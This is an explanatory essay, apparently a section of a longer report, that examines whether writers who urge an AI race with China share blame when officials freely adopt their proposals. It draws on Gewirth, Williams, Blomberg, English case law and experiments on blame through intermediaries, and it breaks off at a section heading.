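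Someone can consistently support the chip controls and oppose a crash programme to build AGI, since slowing China might give everyone more time. So a critic who says that an author's "race policies" did harm has to name the policy. An accident at an American laboratory that was rushing would be exactly the sort of harm the USCC's proposal risked, but not obviously the sort risked by Khan and Chhabra's proposals, which were about exports.

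Of the harms critics describe, the harm to diplomacy is the easiest to illustrate from events so far. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is secondhand and comes from one person, but it describes a harm that American officials would have had trouble seeing from Washington. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in Washington with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026 to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives attacked him for it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to safety was letting any other country set the global standard. The following week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the American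 and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

The race framing has not ruled out safety measures at home either. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump proclaiming in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of them have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

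## Does an official's free choice cancel the blame of whoever prompted it?

Suppose an essay persuaded officials to fund a crash programme that led to a fatal accident. Does the essayist share the moral blame for the deaths? Some philosophers think that a later person who knowingly chooses to do harm takes over the responsibility for it, much as in English criminal law. Others think that someone who deliberately brings about another person's free act can be as much to blame for the result as if he had produced it himself.

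### Gewirth's principle of the intervening action

The philosopher Alan Gewirth set out a precise version of the first view in "Are There Any Absolute Rights?", a 1981 article that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. He imagined terrorists who threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth argued that Abrams must refuse, because his mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by her son. But he had to explain why Abrams would not be to blame if the terrorists carried out their threat and killed thousands of people.

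Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) summarises three familiar explanations that Gewirth rejected: that Abrams would not intend the deaths, that he would only be letting people die, and that respect for his mother comes before good consequences. Against the second, Gewirth pointed out that someone who can save a drowning man by throwing him a rope has a duty to throw it.

Gewirth relied instead on what he called the principle of the intervening action. When a person, A, does or fails to do something that is causally connected to a harm someone else suffers, A is no longer morally responsible for the harm if another person, B, acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or produces it through recklessness. His reason was that B's action is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually occurs. Abrams's refusal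 kills nobody unless the terrorists set off their bomb, and it makes no difference that he can foresee that they will.

Gewirth also applied the principle to an advocate. People repeatedly told Martin Luther King Jr. that he was morally responsible for the riots and deaths that followed the civil rights demonstrations he led. Gewirth replied that King's opponents were responsible, because their intervention sufficed for the riots and injuries. An AI race advocate might offer the same defence. But King's opponents were resisting what he asked for, while officials who adopt an AI race advocate's proposal are doing what the advocate asked. Gewirth's principle covers both cases, so it may be too broad.

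The condition about B's state of mind makes the defence harder to use, because the principle protects the author only when the official has behaved badly. The terrorists want to destroy the city, but a senator who votes for a crash programme wants to make America safer and expects that it will. She doesn't intend an accident, so her vote relieves the author only if she was reckless, which in the usual legal sense means that she knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason. She probably was reckless if experts had warned her that hurried laboratories would skip safety tests and she dismissed the warning, but not if she weighed it and reasonably concluded that losing to China was the greater danger. If she never thought of the danger, she was at most negligent, and Gewirth did not include negligence.

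An official's good faith does not by itself make the author guilty, because Gewirth's principle can only remove responsibility that a person would otherwise have. An author who argued carefully from good evidence may be blameless, but one who was careless with the evidence cannot use the principle to shift the blame to a conscientious senator.

The principle also gives strange results when applied to later decisions. Money from Congress does not cause an accident until engineers build a system and run it. If a laboratory's managers recklessly switched on a system that had failed its tests, their decision would clear both the author and the senator of blame, even if the senator had spent a year telling the managers to hurry.

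Gewirth's reason is also weaker than it looks. Setting off a bomb is sufficient to destroy a city only if the bomb works and nobody disarms it. If we can take those circumstances for granted, we might also take for granted the convictions of a senator who needed only one more argument, which would make the essay sufficient too. Gewirth could reply that another person's choices never count among the circumstances, but that is close to what he was trying to prove.

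In *Gewirth's absolutism*, Green (2007) tested the principle with two variations of the story. In one, the terrorists demand something much less important, such as Abrams's hat, and he still refuses. The principle would still clear him, though it is hard to believe that a man who let a city burn to keep his hat bears no responsibility. In the other, Abrams gives in and kills his mother. Because he does so knowingly and intentionally after the terrorists have made their threat, the principle seems to relieve them of responsibility for her death. Green concluded that the principle fails in both cases.

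One might save the principle by restricting it to cases that involve someone's rights. Pomona College class notes object that if the principle is wrong about responsibility in other cases, it needs some special reason to be right in these. An AI race advocate could say that publishing is the exercise of a right, as King's marches were. But a right to publish gives others a reason not to stop the advocate, who can still exercise that right carelessly.

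### The autonomy doctrine and respect for the later chooser

The autonomy doctrine handles the terrorists better because it includes a condition about pressure. As *Finis for Novus Actus?* (Williams 1989) states it, the later person must be old enough to be responsible, be of sound mind and know fully what he is doing. He must also be free of intimidation or other stress resulting from the first person's conduct. If he meets these conditions, he "replaces" the first person "as the responsible actor". Terrorists who had threatened Abrams could not use his decision to escape blame.

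This version does not require intent to harm or recklessness, so a well-meaning senator could relieve the author of blame if she knew enough about what she was voting for. But the statutory wording Williams later proposed required the person who acts later to be guilty of the offence in question, so the author again loses his protection when the official has done nothing wrong.

Williams thought that, when we assign responsibility, we should treat a person's will as the prime cause of what the person does. As du Bois-Pedain (2021) notes in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he denied that the doctrine was a scientific theory, accepted that behaviour has causes that people can study, and allowed judges to consider those causes when sentencing.

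The best reason to hold that an official's free choice cancels the blame of whoever prompted it is respect for the official. A senator has staff and classified briefings, and she can call hearings and vote no. The voters gave the decision to her, and saying that an essay made her do it treats her as less than fully in charge of her own vote. It also gives her an excuse, and an official who can blame the experts has less reason to question them.

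The doctrine also protects the earlier person. Williams called it an extreme view that everyone must act so as not to lead others to cause harm. He thought American courts had "transgressed the bounds of reason" by awarding damages to smokers who said that tobacco companies had negligently caused their addiction. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) similarly argues that people would be insecure in their ordinary affairs if they had to worry about what others might culpably do as a result of their lawful actions. Policy writers would have more to worry about than most, since they publish to influence what others do.

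In a 1985 article, Kadish explained complicity much as Williams did, as the law's way of reaching people who intentionally help or encourage a crime but do not count as causing it. In a passage Williams cites, Hart and Honoré said that an instigator causes the crime only if he uses threats, lies or authority. If he offers a bribe or disinterested advice, the criminal acts only "in consequence of" the instigator's conduct. Williams thought it would be clearer to say that both kinds of instigator may cause the crime in fact, but that the law imputes it only to the one who threatened, lied or gave orders. On this view, an honest advocate of an AI race may well be a factual cause of the policy and still not answer for it.

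The argument from respect has a gap, though. Respecting the senator means holding her responsible for her vote, but it does not obviously mean that nobody else can be held responsible too.

### Blomberg's two killings

Olle Blomberg uses this gap in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (2023), which compares two killings. In one case, Testimony, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, but Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, believing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him dead.

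In Lone Killer, Stringer does the shooting himself, again with a 0.8 chance of success, and Mouzone again dies. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing in both cases. He uses "fully" to mean that Stringer has no excuse and that his blame is in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar can be fully to blame as well, since the word does not imply that Stringer alone is to blame.

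The argument begins with basic actions, which are those a person controls directly, such as a decision or the movement of a finger. Blomberg lists five conditions that are together enough to make someone responsible for such an action:

- he has direct control over it, so that he does it freely;
- he knows what he is doing;
- he is aware of its moral significance;
- he can feel and understand moral sentiments such as guilt and indignation;
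- the desires or values that moved him are his own, and nobody produced them by manipulation that bypassed his reasoning.

He is also to blame if the action is morally wrong and shows ill will, indifference or a lack of concern.

Once a shooter has pulled the trigger, he doesn't directly control what happens, and the bullet might hit a passing bird. Blomberg therefore needs a principle that extends responsibility from an action to its outcome, and he adapts one from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. If someone is responsible for an action that causes an outcome, and he intended and foresaw that the action would or probably would cause it in roughly that way, he is responsible for the outcome and for bringing it about. Similarly, if he is to blame for the action at least partly because he intended and foresaw the outcome, he is to blame for the outcome too. The words "in roughly that way"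 exclude flukes.

Stringer causes Mouzone's death by moving his finger in Lone Killer and by moving his lips and vocal cords in Testimony. Both times the death comes about in the way he intended and foresaw, so by these principles he is responsible and to blame in both cases. Talking to Omar may even be more reliable than shooting if Stringer is a bad shot. Neither principle makes an exception when the cause works through another person's free choice.

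Omar's responsibility is not reduced, which answers the worry about respect. Each man's blame depends on his own will. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the brutality.

Stringer's statement was also true. This is the most uncomfortable feature of the case for race authors, because it means that accuracy doesn't excuse someone who speaks in order to do harm. Blomberg's real examples include people who publish the identities of convicted criminals or political activists online, intending others to harass or attack them. Their readers choose freely and the information may be correct, but few of us would call these publishers blameless.

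Two further cases support the argument. In Authority, Stringer leads a criminal organisation and orders a subordinate, Roland, to kill Mouzone. In Deception, the person Omar loved really did die in an accident, and Stringer fabricates evidence that Mouzone was the murderer. Blomberg expects most people to blame Stringer for both killings. He then asks what Stringer has in those cases that he lacks in Testimony. Giving orders lets Stringer foresee what Roland will do, and his knowledge of Omar's character lets him foresee what Omar will do, whether he tells him a lie or the truth. (Others, including David Atenasio, think Authority is different because Roland acts on Stringer's behalf.)

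A defender of the autonomy doctrine can resist the step from Deception to Testimony because Stringer's lie in Deception deprives Omar of the chance to decide on the facts, while in Testimony Omar knows everything he needs to know. Stringer does treat Omar differently in the two cases, and that may make Omar less to blame in Deception. But it would make Stringer more to blame for the killing only if blame were a fixed amount to be divided between them, which Blomberg denies. Lone Killer also shows that Stringer can be fully to blame for Mouzone's death without deceiving anyone.

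### Can one person cause another's free act?

Blomberg's principles apply only if Stringer's words caused Omar's act, and some philosophers deny that anything but Omar could have caused it. Crooked Timber's *Jimmy Doyle on human agency* (2005) quotes a version of this view that Doyle published after the 2005 London bombings. Doyle held that the cause of a human action is a person and never an event, and he took the doctrine of *novus actus interveniens* to express this. According to the post, if he is right, much of social science and history rests on a mistake.

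Blomberg adds that asking for directions would be hard to make sense of if one person's words could not cause another's intentional reply. He also argues that someone can cause an act without making it unavoidable. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison becomes a cause of death, but if he keeps the antidote in his pocket, Stringer has still caused the death. In the same way, it can be up to a senator whether an essay becomes a cause of her vote.

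A subtler objection is that prompting can be a cause, but the wrong sort. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that a person is responsible for a result only if his behaviour is its most robust cause among all the earlier events. A cause is robust if it would still have had its effect in somewhat different circumstances. Omar keeps adjusting to what he finds, and he might have gone home if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. So his own intention is usually a more robust cause of what he does than anything Stringer told him.

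Blomberg replies that Omar's desire for revenge might be so steady that he would hardly ever turn back. He adds that a killer who uses complicated contraptions, any part of which could easily fail, is no less a killer when they work. His most extreme example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A supremely intelligent being called Diana arranges the atoms of a fertilised egg, having calculated that the resulting person will, thirty years later, decide after careful thought to do what she wants. If she wants a murder, she is surely responsible for it, even though the smallest disturbance could have prevented it. Blomberg thinks robustness matters only because it usually makes results easier to foresee, and Diana can foresee them without it.

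Unlike Diana, a race author who posts an essay online seldom knows which officials will read it, let alone what they will do about it. An adviser who has worked beside an official for years can better predict her decision. So Blomberg's reply removes a general excuse for prompters, but many individual authors still have the ordinary excuse that they could not have known what an official would do.

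The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, whether or not the behaviour is voluntary. He also compared prompting someone to pulling a trigger. If a commonplace stimulus is enough to make a person act, their own character explains most of the act, but if it takes a very strong stimulus, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied it.

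Du Bois-Pedain uses Feinberg's approach to explain the English case of Wallace, who poured acid over a former lover while he slept. His injuries left him in constant pain, and when doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is lawful. Doctors there gave him a lethal injection. His choice was free, deliberate and informed, as the Belgian doctors had to confirm before acting on it. The trial judge ruled that Wallace had no case to answer for murder. The Court of Appeal disagreed and left the question to the jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. Du Bois-Pedain thinks the victim's choice did not break the chain of causation, since only an overwhelming stimulus could have brought him to it.

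Essays don't overwhelm senators in that way. The two parts of Feinberg's test also conflict when the official is already eager for a race. Her decision is predictable, which tends to keep the author connected to it, but she needed only a slight push, which makes the decision mostly her own. Du Bois-Pedain answers that someone who consciously exploits another person's weakness is not excused because that person was easy to prompt. An author who picked out the most alarmed officials and wrote to inflame them would have less excuse than one who wrote for the general public.

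### Is the doctrine only a good rule for courts?

Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer in Testimony, so the law might still seem to be evidence against Blomberg's view. Legal systems differ on Deception. A US court could convict Stringer of instigating murder. A German court could convict him as a perpetrator in his own right, under a doctrine called "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator," even though Omar would also be guilty of the murder.

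Blomberg accepts that the autonomy doctrine may be good legal policy. Courts judge events from outside and after the fact, so they can rarely be sure what a prompter foresaw. Threats, lies and orders are usually good evidence of ill will and control, so it makes sense for the law to treat them differently from true statements. Moral blame, however, depends on what the prompter intended and foresaw, even if nobody can prove it. This is a fair reply, though anyone who wants to blame a particular author in public still faces the difficulty of proving what that author intended and foresaw.

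Williams would have objected that criminal law is closer to morality than this suggests. He contrasted it with tort law, which treats someone who instigates a tort as a joint cause of the result. He thought tort law was preoccupied with compensating victims. But du Bois-Pedain shows that criminal courts do not apply the doctrine consistently either. In one case, a wounded victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and the attacker was still responsible for the death even though the refusal was carefully considered. In another, a police officer fired at a gunman who was using a hostage as a shield, and killed the hostage. The officer's conduct was voluntary enough for civil liability, but it did not break the causal chain between the gunman and the death. Du Bois-Pedain finds it odd that the man in *Kennedy*, a drug addict craving his next dose, became the model of a free and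 informed agent.

She also criticised the reasoning behind the 2021 decision to uphold Field's murder conviction, because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky. But she thought Field could still be responsible for the death because of his long campaign to drive Farquhar to drink.

If a prompter can cause a free act, it becomes less clear why the law needs complicity as a separate category. Blomberg notes that Michael Moore and Saba Bazargan-Forward have used arguments similar to his to conclude that separate liability for accomplices is unnecessary, since the ordinary rules about causing harm would already cover someone whose encouragement led to a crime. Du Bois-Pedain thinks an accomplice's influence can be causal, but that the rules of complicity are still useful because they specify and limit what accomplices answer for.

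This dispute matters to AI race advocates because a person can be complicit only in someone else's wrongdoing. Officials who fund a crash programme in good faith commit no crime and perhaps no moral wrong, so the advocate may not be an accomplice to anything. If Moore and Bazargan-Forward are right, a critic could still ask whether the advocate culpably caused the harm, even if the advocate was not an accomplice.

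### Authors who do not intend the harm

Stringer wants Mouzone dead, but nothing suggests that race authors want an AI accident, which severely limits what Blomberg's argument can show about them. They do usually intend officials to adopt their proposals. An author who publishes for that purpose, foresees that it will probably work, and succeeds in roughly the way he planned is responsible for the adoption, even if the officials chose freely.

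Even that may be hard to establish. A recommendation from a commission like the NSCAI usually has a much lower chance of full adoption than Stringer's 0.8. But Blomberg offers his principle as one sufficient condition for responsibility, and there may be others. Du Bois-Pedain argues that a low chance of success does not generally excuse people who bring about a prohibited result on purpose, because in an important sense they make their own luck. Her argument concerns crimes, where the intention itself is a reason not to act, so it applies to authors only if there was something wrong with seeking the policy.

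An author can also be responsible for a policy's adoption without being to blame for the accident. Under Blomberg's second principle, blame for an action passes to its result only if the person was already to blame for the action because he intended that result. Advocating a policy that one sincerely believes will protect people does not show ill will. The accident would be a side effect, whether the author foresaw it, should have foreseen it, or could not have foreseen it.

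The argument also depends on outcome luck, the idea that what a person is to blame for can depend on results beyond his control. Blomberg assumes this without trying to prove it. Someone who rejects outcome luck would blame Stringer for trying to kill Mouzone, and would blame him just as much if the bullet had hit the bird. Two essayists might exaggerate the same evidence with the same carelessness, but one persuades the Senate and nobody reads the other. Without outcome luck, they are equally to blame, and neither is to blame for the accident itself.

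So rejecting outcome luck frees the successful essayist from blame for the deaths, but the senator's free choice is not the reason. The essayist would be equally free of that blame if his essay had somehow caused the accident directly. On an intermediate view, which Blomberg attributes to Michael Zimmerman, luck affects what people are to blame for but not how much they are to blame. The successful essayist would then be to blame for the deaths and the unread one would not, but they would deserve equal blame.

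If we accept outcome luck, recklessness and negligence are the likeliest grounds for blaming a race author for an accident. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a person can recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's free wrongdoing and be to blame for it, though not fully. He compares this to a drunk driver killing a pedestrian. Blomberg thinks the driver's responsibility for the death is second-class because he was reckless rather than malicious, not, as people sometimes say, because it derives from his earlier decision to drink. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, nobody would consider him less responsible because he made the decision earlier.

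Blomberg also discusses a case from the philosopher Holly Smith that is closer to policy advice. A doctor negligently fails to tell a colleague about a recent finding that the usual treatment for premature infants has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and it harms an infant. Smith blames the doctor for the harm, and Blomberg thinks the doctor is just as much to blame for the colleague's use of the treatment. By analogy, a race author might be at fault for leaving out evidence that officials needed. The case does not refute the autonomy doctrine, though, because the colleague's decision was not informed.

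Kadish's example of a safe tests the doctrine. A bedridden employee needs some records from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a man he knows is a career burglar. The employee realises that the burglar may come back to steal, and the burglar later does, knowing exactly what he is doing. Under the usual rule the employee is not an accomplice, because he risked the theft but did not intend it. If he had recklessly caused a death directly, however, he could be guilty of manslaughter.

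Kadish considered three reasons for treating the two so differently. The first was the worry about punishing people who lack the perpetrator's guilt, which he thought the law could address by confining reckless complicity to crimes that a perpetrator can commit recklessly. The second was the fear of discouraging lawful activity, which he did not think ruled out liability for reckless complicity. The third was an ethic of individualism, which holds that people are not responsible for what others do. Kadish believed this ethic was the real reason for the rule, and he called it deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic". He did not recommend changing the law, because he distrusted any large extension of American criminal justice. But his doubts weaken the moral case for the doctrine, especially because he had done so much to explain its place in the law.

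A race author who knew of a serious danger and pressed for the policy without good reason is in some ways like the man with the safe. But he has defences that the man with the safe lacks. If he reasonably believed that the alternative was worse, he was not reckless. Officials were also supposed to check his argument before acting on it, which no one expects of a burglar.

Negligence requires less, since a person can be negligent about a danger he never noticed. Du Bois-Pedain explains that the danger must still have been foreseeable, because a harm that someone could not have been expected to foresee gave him no reason to act differently. This would excuse an author whose readers used his work in some bizarre way, but not one who called for a race without considering that competitors tend to hurry.

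The harm must also come from what was wrong with the author's conduct. Du Bois-Pedain draws a principle of this kind from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Hughes*. Hughes was driving without a licence or insurance when a tired driver, high on heroin, swerved into his path and died in the collision. Hughes should not have been on the road, but he was driving carefully, and the court held that he had not caused the death in the sense the offence required. An author who exaggerated China's chip output would be in a similar position if officials ignored his figures and acted on a sound argument elsewhere in the essay.

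## Do people in fact blame the prompter less when someone else decides?

Hart and Honoré based their account on common sense, so it ought to match the judgements ordinary people make. Psychologists and economists have studied those judgements using stories and games in which one person causes harm through another. Participants usually blamed the first person less than if he had done the harm himself. But they seldom excused him entirely, and the reduction in blame tended to be smaller when they knew he had foreseen or intended the harm.

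### Selling a drug to a company that will raise the price

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, whose price increases raised some patients' monthly costs from $160 to $1,100. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment based on the case, in which 150 people recruited online read about a company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. Some read that the company raised the price to $9, and others that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. On a scale from 1 (not at all unethical) to 10 (very unethical), participants rated the company 6.85 on average when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, even though patients paid more after the sale.

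A third group read both versions and tended to think the sale was worse. The researchers found the same reversal with a story about toxic land (165 participants) and another about a polluting power plant (69 participants).

The indirect version of each story also involved more harm, so these experiments changed two things at once. The researchers then fixed the price at $9 and varied what the first company knew and controlled. They showed one version each to 518 Kentucky residents and all four to 44 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

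| What the first company did | Average rating from people who saw one version | Average rating from people who saw all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights, knowing the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired the other company to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw only one version judged the first company more leniently even when it had kept full control under a contract. Telling them that the company knew the price would rise made their ratings only slightly harsher, and the difference could have been chance. People who compared all four versions were not more lenient when they were told the company knew. They were still more lenient about the plain sale, which is reasonable because that version did not say whether the company expected the increase.

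People also judged the company more harshly when they first considered whether it had a bad motive. In a further experiment with 142 people, everyone who read about a sale learned that the company knew the price would rise. Those who considered, before rating the company, whether it had sold the drug to avoid bad publicity rated it 5.42. Those who considered this only afterwards rated it 4.40, compared with 6.36 for a company that raised the price itself. Considering the motive first therefore closed about half the gap between the ratings for selling the drug and for raising its price directly.

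These participants judged how unethical the company was, which isn't quite the same as how much it was to blame. Cushman (2008) found that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what a person believed and wanted, while judgements of blame and punishment also depend on whether the person caused the harm. The people who read about the drug may have given the seller the benefit of the doubt about its motives, without thinking the buyer's decision broke a causal link.

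### Paying to punish

Economists have measured blame by letting people spend money to punish one another. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, or give nine each to himself and the second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose between these splits. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

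When the first player chose the unfair split himself, he lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When he delegated and the second player chose it, the first player lost only 1.31 points and the second lost 3.96. The pattern held when 96 other students played for ten rounds. The first players seem to have expected delegation to reduce their punishment, since 56 percent delegated when punishment was possible and only 17 percent when it was not.

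Another version of the experiment, with 132 students, weakens the support this result gives the autonomy doctrine. In that version, the first player could delegate only to a die. He lost 4.64 points when he chose the unfair split himself and 2.98 when the die produced it. Delegating to a die therefore reduced his punishment by 1.66 points, compared with 2.96 for delegating to a person. A die doesn't make free decisions, so more than half of the reduction can arise without a free decision by someone else. The punishers may have given the player credit for leaving open the chance of a fair result.

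The seven-point limit may also have exaggerated the shift, because a punisher who spent all seven points on the second player had none left for the first. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, avoided this problem by letting an observer punish only one player. That player could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a poorer player, or could take the money from an intermediary, who would then have less to pass on. Observers punished him less when he went through the intermediary, even if the intermediary was passive. A passive intermediary makes no free choice between the taking and the loss, so the autonomy doctrine cannot explain the leniency. Coffman also found that using an intermediary reduced the rewards people gave for charity, so the effect isn't limited to blame.

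Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of each player's responsibility based on how much he raised the probability of the unfair result. Suppose officials were 30 percent likely to adopt a crash programme, an essay raised this to 35 percent, and they then adopted it. The essay contributed five of the 70 percentage points between the initial probability and certainty, so the essayist would be about 7 percent responsible. In the Zurich games, this measure explained punishment better than measures based on the outcome or on intentions. But the students knew the rules and could roughly predict how others would play, whereas nobody knows these probabilities for a real essay.

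### Hired attackers

In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked participants to rate events in sequences that ended badly. Participants considered intentional acts more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events. Later studies also cite this work as evidence that people see the event nearest the harm as more of a cause, and hold someone less responsible for a harm that was hard to foresee. This evidence suggests that people would blame an official's deliberate decision more than an essay that came before it, though they may still blame the essayist to some degree.

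Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, tested this with a story loosely based on an English murder case. Adam instructs Ben, a hired attacker, to injure Veronica, and she dies. Ninety people in Britain rated Adam's blame at 83.4 out of 100 and Ben's at 91.0. They also rated Ben as more causally responsible, by 89.9 to 75.0. The two blame scores total far more than 100, so these participants did not treat blame as a fixed sum, where more for one person means less for another.

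In another version, Veronica survives the attack but later dies when her injured leg makes her fall downstairs. Ratings of both men's causal responsibility dropped slightly, but the averages stayed above 75, and blame did not reliably decrease.

A third study, with 136 participants, varied what each man intended. When Adam had asked Ben only to rough Veronica up, participants gave Adam a blame score of 85.2 and Ben 94.0. When Adam had asked Ben to kill her, the scores were nearly equal, at 91.9 for Adam and 92.3 for Ben. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that scores so near the top of the scale may have hidden small differences.

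They consider these results consistent with *novus actus interveniens*, since Adam was less able to foresee a death he had not asked for. But the autonomy doctrine also implies that, if Adam requested only a beating, he should be relieved of more responsibility when Ben killed Veronica deliberately than when he killed her by accident. The study found no such effect, because the gap between the two men did not depend on Ben's intention. A defender of Hart and Honoré could reply that their formula excludes people who act in concert, as Adam and Ben did at least until Ben exceeded his instructions.

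Writers who advocate an AI race resemble the version of Adam who did not want anyone to die, except that he ordered a crime and they have not. People would probably blame these writers less than the officials for an accident, but because the writers did not intend it rather than because the officials made the decision.

### Causes that work in many circumstances

A cause is robust if it would still have worked in other circumstances. Blomberg thinks robustness matters only because it makes results easier to foresee. Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, separated robustness from foreseeability in stories about job candidates preparing for an exam on one of two topics. A candidate who studied both topics for three days had a 50 percent chance of passing, whichever topic came up. A candidate who studied a single topic for three days had a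 70 percent chance if that topic came up and a 30 percent chance if it did not.

If both topics are equally likely to come up, the two candidates have the same chance of passing before the exam. Yet 20 students rated successful candidates who had studied both topics as more responsible for passing, by 69.8 to 52.8 out of 100. A further experiment with 60 students, half of whom rated responsibility, confirmed the result. So people seem to take robustness into account when they judge responsibility, even when it does not improve the odds. Blomberg's explanation does not predict this.

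The small first experiment also included an intervening decision. When the head of recruitment overrode the computer and picked the topic himself, students held successful candidates somewhat less responsible. But he did nothing wrong by choosing a topic, and the candidates wanted to pass, so the results are more relevant to whether an author is responsible for getting a policy adopted than to whether he is to blame for an accident. They suggest that people would hold an author more responsible for the adoption if his argument would have persuaded whoever was in office than if it succeeded only because one official was sympathetic.

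### Advisers and large audiences

People may not blame advisers any less when someone else makes the decision. In *The Power of Advice*, Hanson, Starr and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge human and robot advisers in moral decisions. In their first experiment, with 555 participants, people blamed advisers about as much as they would have blamed them for making the decision themselves. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 1,326 participants, which included the person or robot who received the advice. Participants also penalised deciders for ignoring moral advice. If voters react the same way, officials have a reason to follow a prominent commission's advice even when they doubt it.

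Advice can also protect the person who follows it. In the experiments in *Moral Perceptions of Advised Actions*, people punished a selfish decision much less if an adviser had recommended it, even though everyone knew that the advisers had an incentive to tell decision-makers what they wanted to hear. Officials might therefore be blamed somewhat less if an essay or commission recommends what they already wanted to do. The result concerns the punishment of the decision-maker, so we can't infer from it whether the adviser takes on the blame that the decision-maker avoids.

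The closest evidence on large audiences is *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026), which reports four experiments with 1,777 participants in total. Participants traced harm up to two steps back through a chain of human actions and blamed whoever had started it. They blamed the initiator more when the behaviour branched out and did more damage. On this evidence, influencing many readers can increase the blame an author receives.

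Still, none of these experiments closely matches an author who persuades a legislator. The drug company owned the drug, the first player in Zurich held the right to decide, and Adam gave Ben instructions. Each could have prevented the harm by choosing differently. An author has no decision to delegate and cannot stop officials from reaching the same conclusion without him, which is a reason to blame him less than a delegator. But there is also a reason to blame him more, because he argues for a particular policy when he advocates a race, while the Zurich player who delegated did not ask for the unfair split.

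The advisers in Hanson and colleagues' research are a better comparison, but they advised a known recipient on a single moral choice. An essayist may not know his readers, and officials may have heard the same argument from many others. Grinfeld and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people held each contributor less responsible when the others' actions would have been enough anyway. By that reasoning, people would hold the writers who supplied the AI Action Plan's slogan less responsible than a commissioner who devised a specific programme.

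The person closest to the harm does not always get the most blame either. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) describes an oil spill for which people held the company that made the decision more responsible than the company that carried it out. An AI laboratory that carries out a government programme might therefore receive less blame than the officials who ordered it. In *Blame and praise Responsibility attribution patterns in decision chains* (2024), five voters decided in turn how to divide money, and the people affected could reward or punish them. The responsibility attributed to each voter depended mostly on how they had voted and whether their vote was pivotal to the outcome. An author who advocates an AI race differs from these voters in having no vote on the policy.

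### Is the discount justified?

Part of this reduction in blame seems to reflect a real moral difference. A person who acts through someone else often knows less about what will happen and has less control over it. He may also leave a good result possible, as the Zurich players did when they delegated. People who compared all four versions of the drug story blamed the company less for acting through someone else only when its knowledge and control were unclear. That is a sensible way to judge, and it would mean less blame for a race author who could not have known what officials would do with his essay.

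Paharia and colleagues, however, call the leniency a bias. They point out that people who saw one version at a time were easier on the seller even when it had full control, and that people who compared the stories reversed their judgement. They suspect that many people treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that a second wrongdoer seems to reduce the first one's share. One of Cushman's results also suggests a bias. People judged someone who tried and failed to cause harm more leniently if the same harm then happened independently than if it did not happen at all. The attempt was the same in both cases, and the independent harm is no obvious reason to forgive it.

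The experiments give more support for blaming prompters less when they lacked knowledge or control than for blaming them less merely because someone else freely made the decision. This weakens the autonomy doctrine's appeal to common sense but does not refute the doctrine, which has other arguments in its favour. Comparing cases side by side may also help in judging race authors. Someone inclined to excuse an author could imagine an official who had the same evidence and aim but ordered the programme himself. If the official seems reckless and the author does not, the difference should come from something the author did not know or could not control.

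## Do authors and advisers answer for decisions made on their advice?

When an official follows bad advice, people usually blame the official. By contrast, Chinese emperors whose decisions went wrong are said to have cut off their ministers' feet or pickled the ministers in brine. The political theorist Dennis Thompson recounts this in "Ascribing Responsibility to Advisers in Government" (1983). *The Responsibility of Advisers* (Thompson 2004), a reprint of that essay, argues that people have since become too willing to excuse advisers. They now commonly assume that an adviser bears no responsibility for a decision unless he deceived the official or did some other wrong that the official could not have been expected to allow for.

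Thompson criticises three claims that people make on advisers' behalf, about cause, intention and role. Each treats one feature of the relationship between adviser and official as the only test of responsibility. He thinks that none can settle responsibility on its own, but that each, "substantially modified", may have a place in a full account.

### Cause, intention and role

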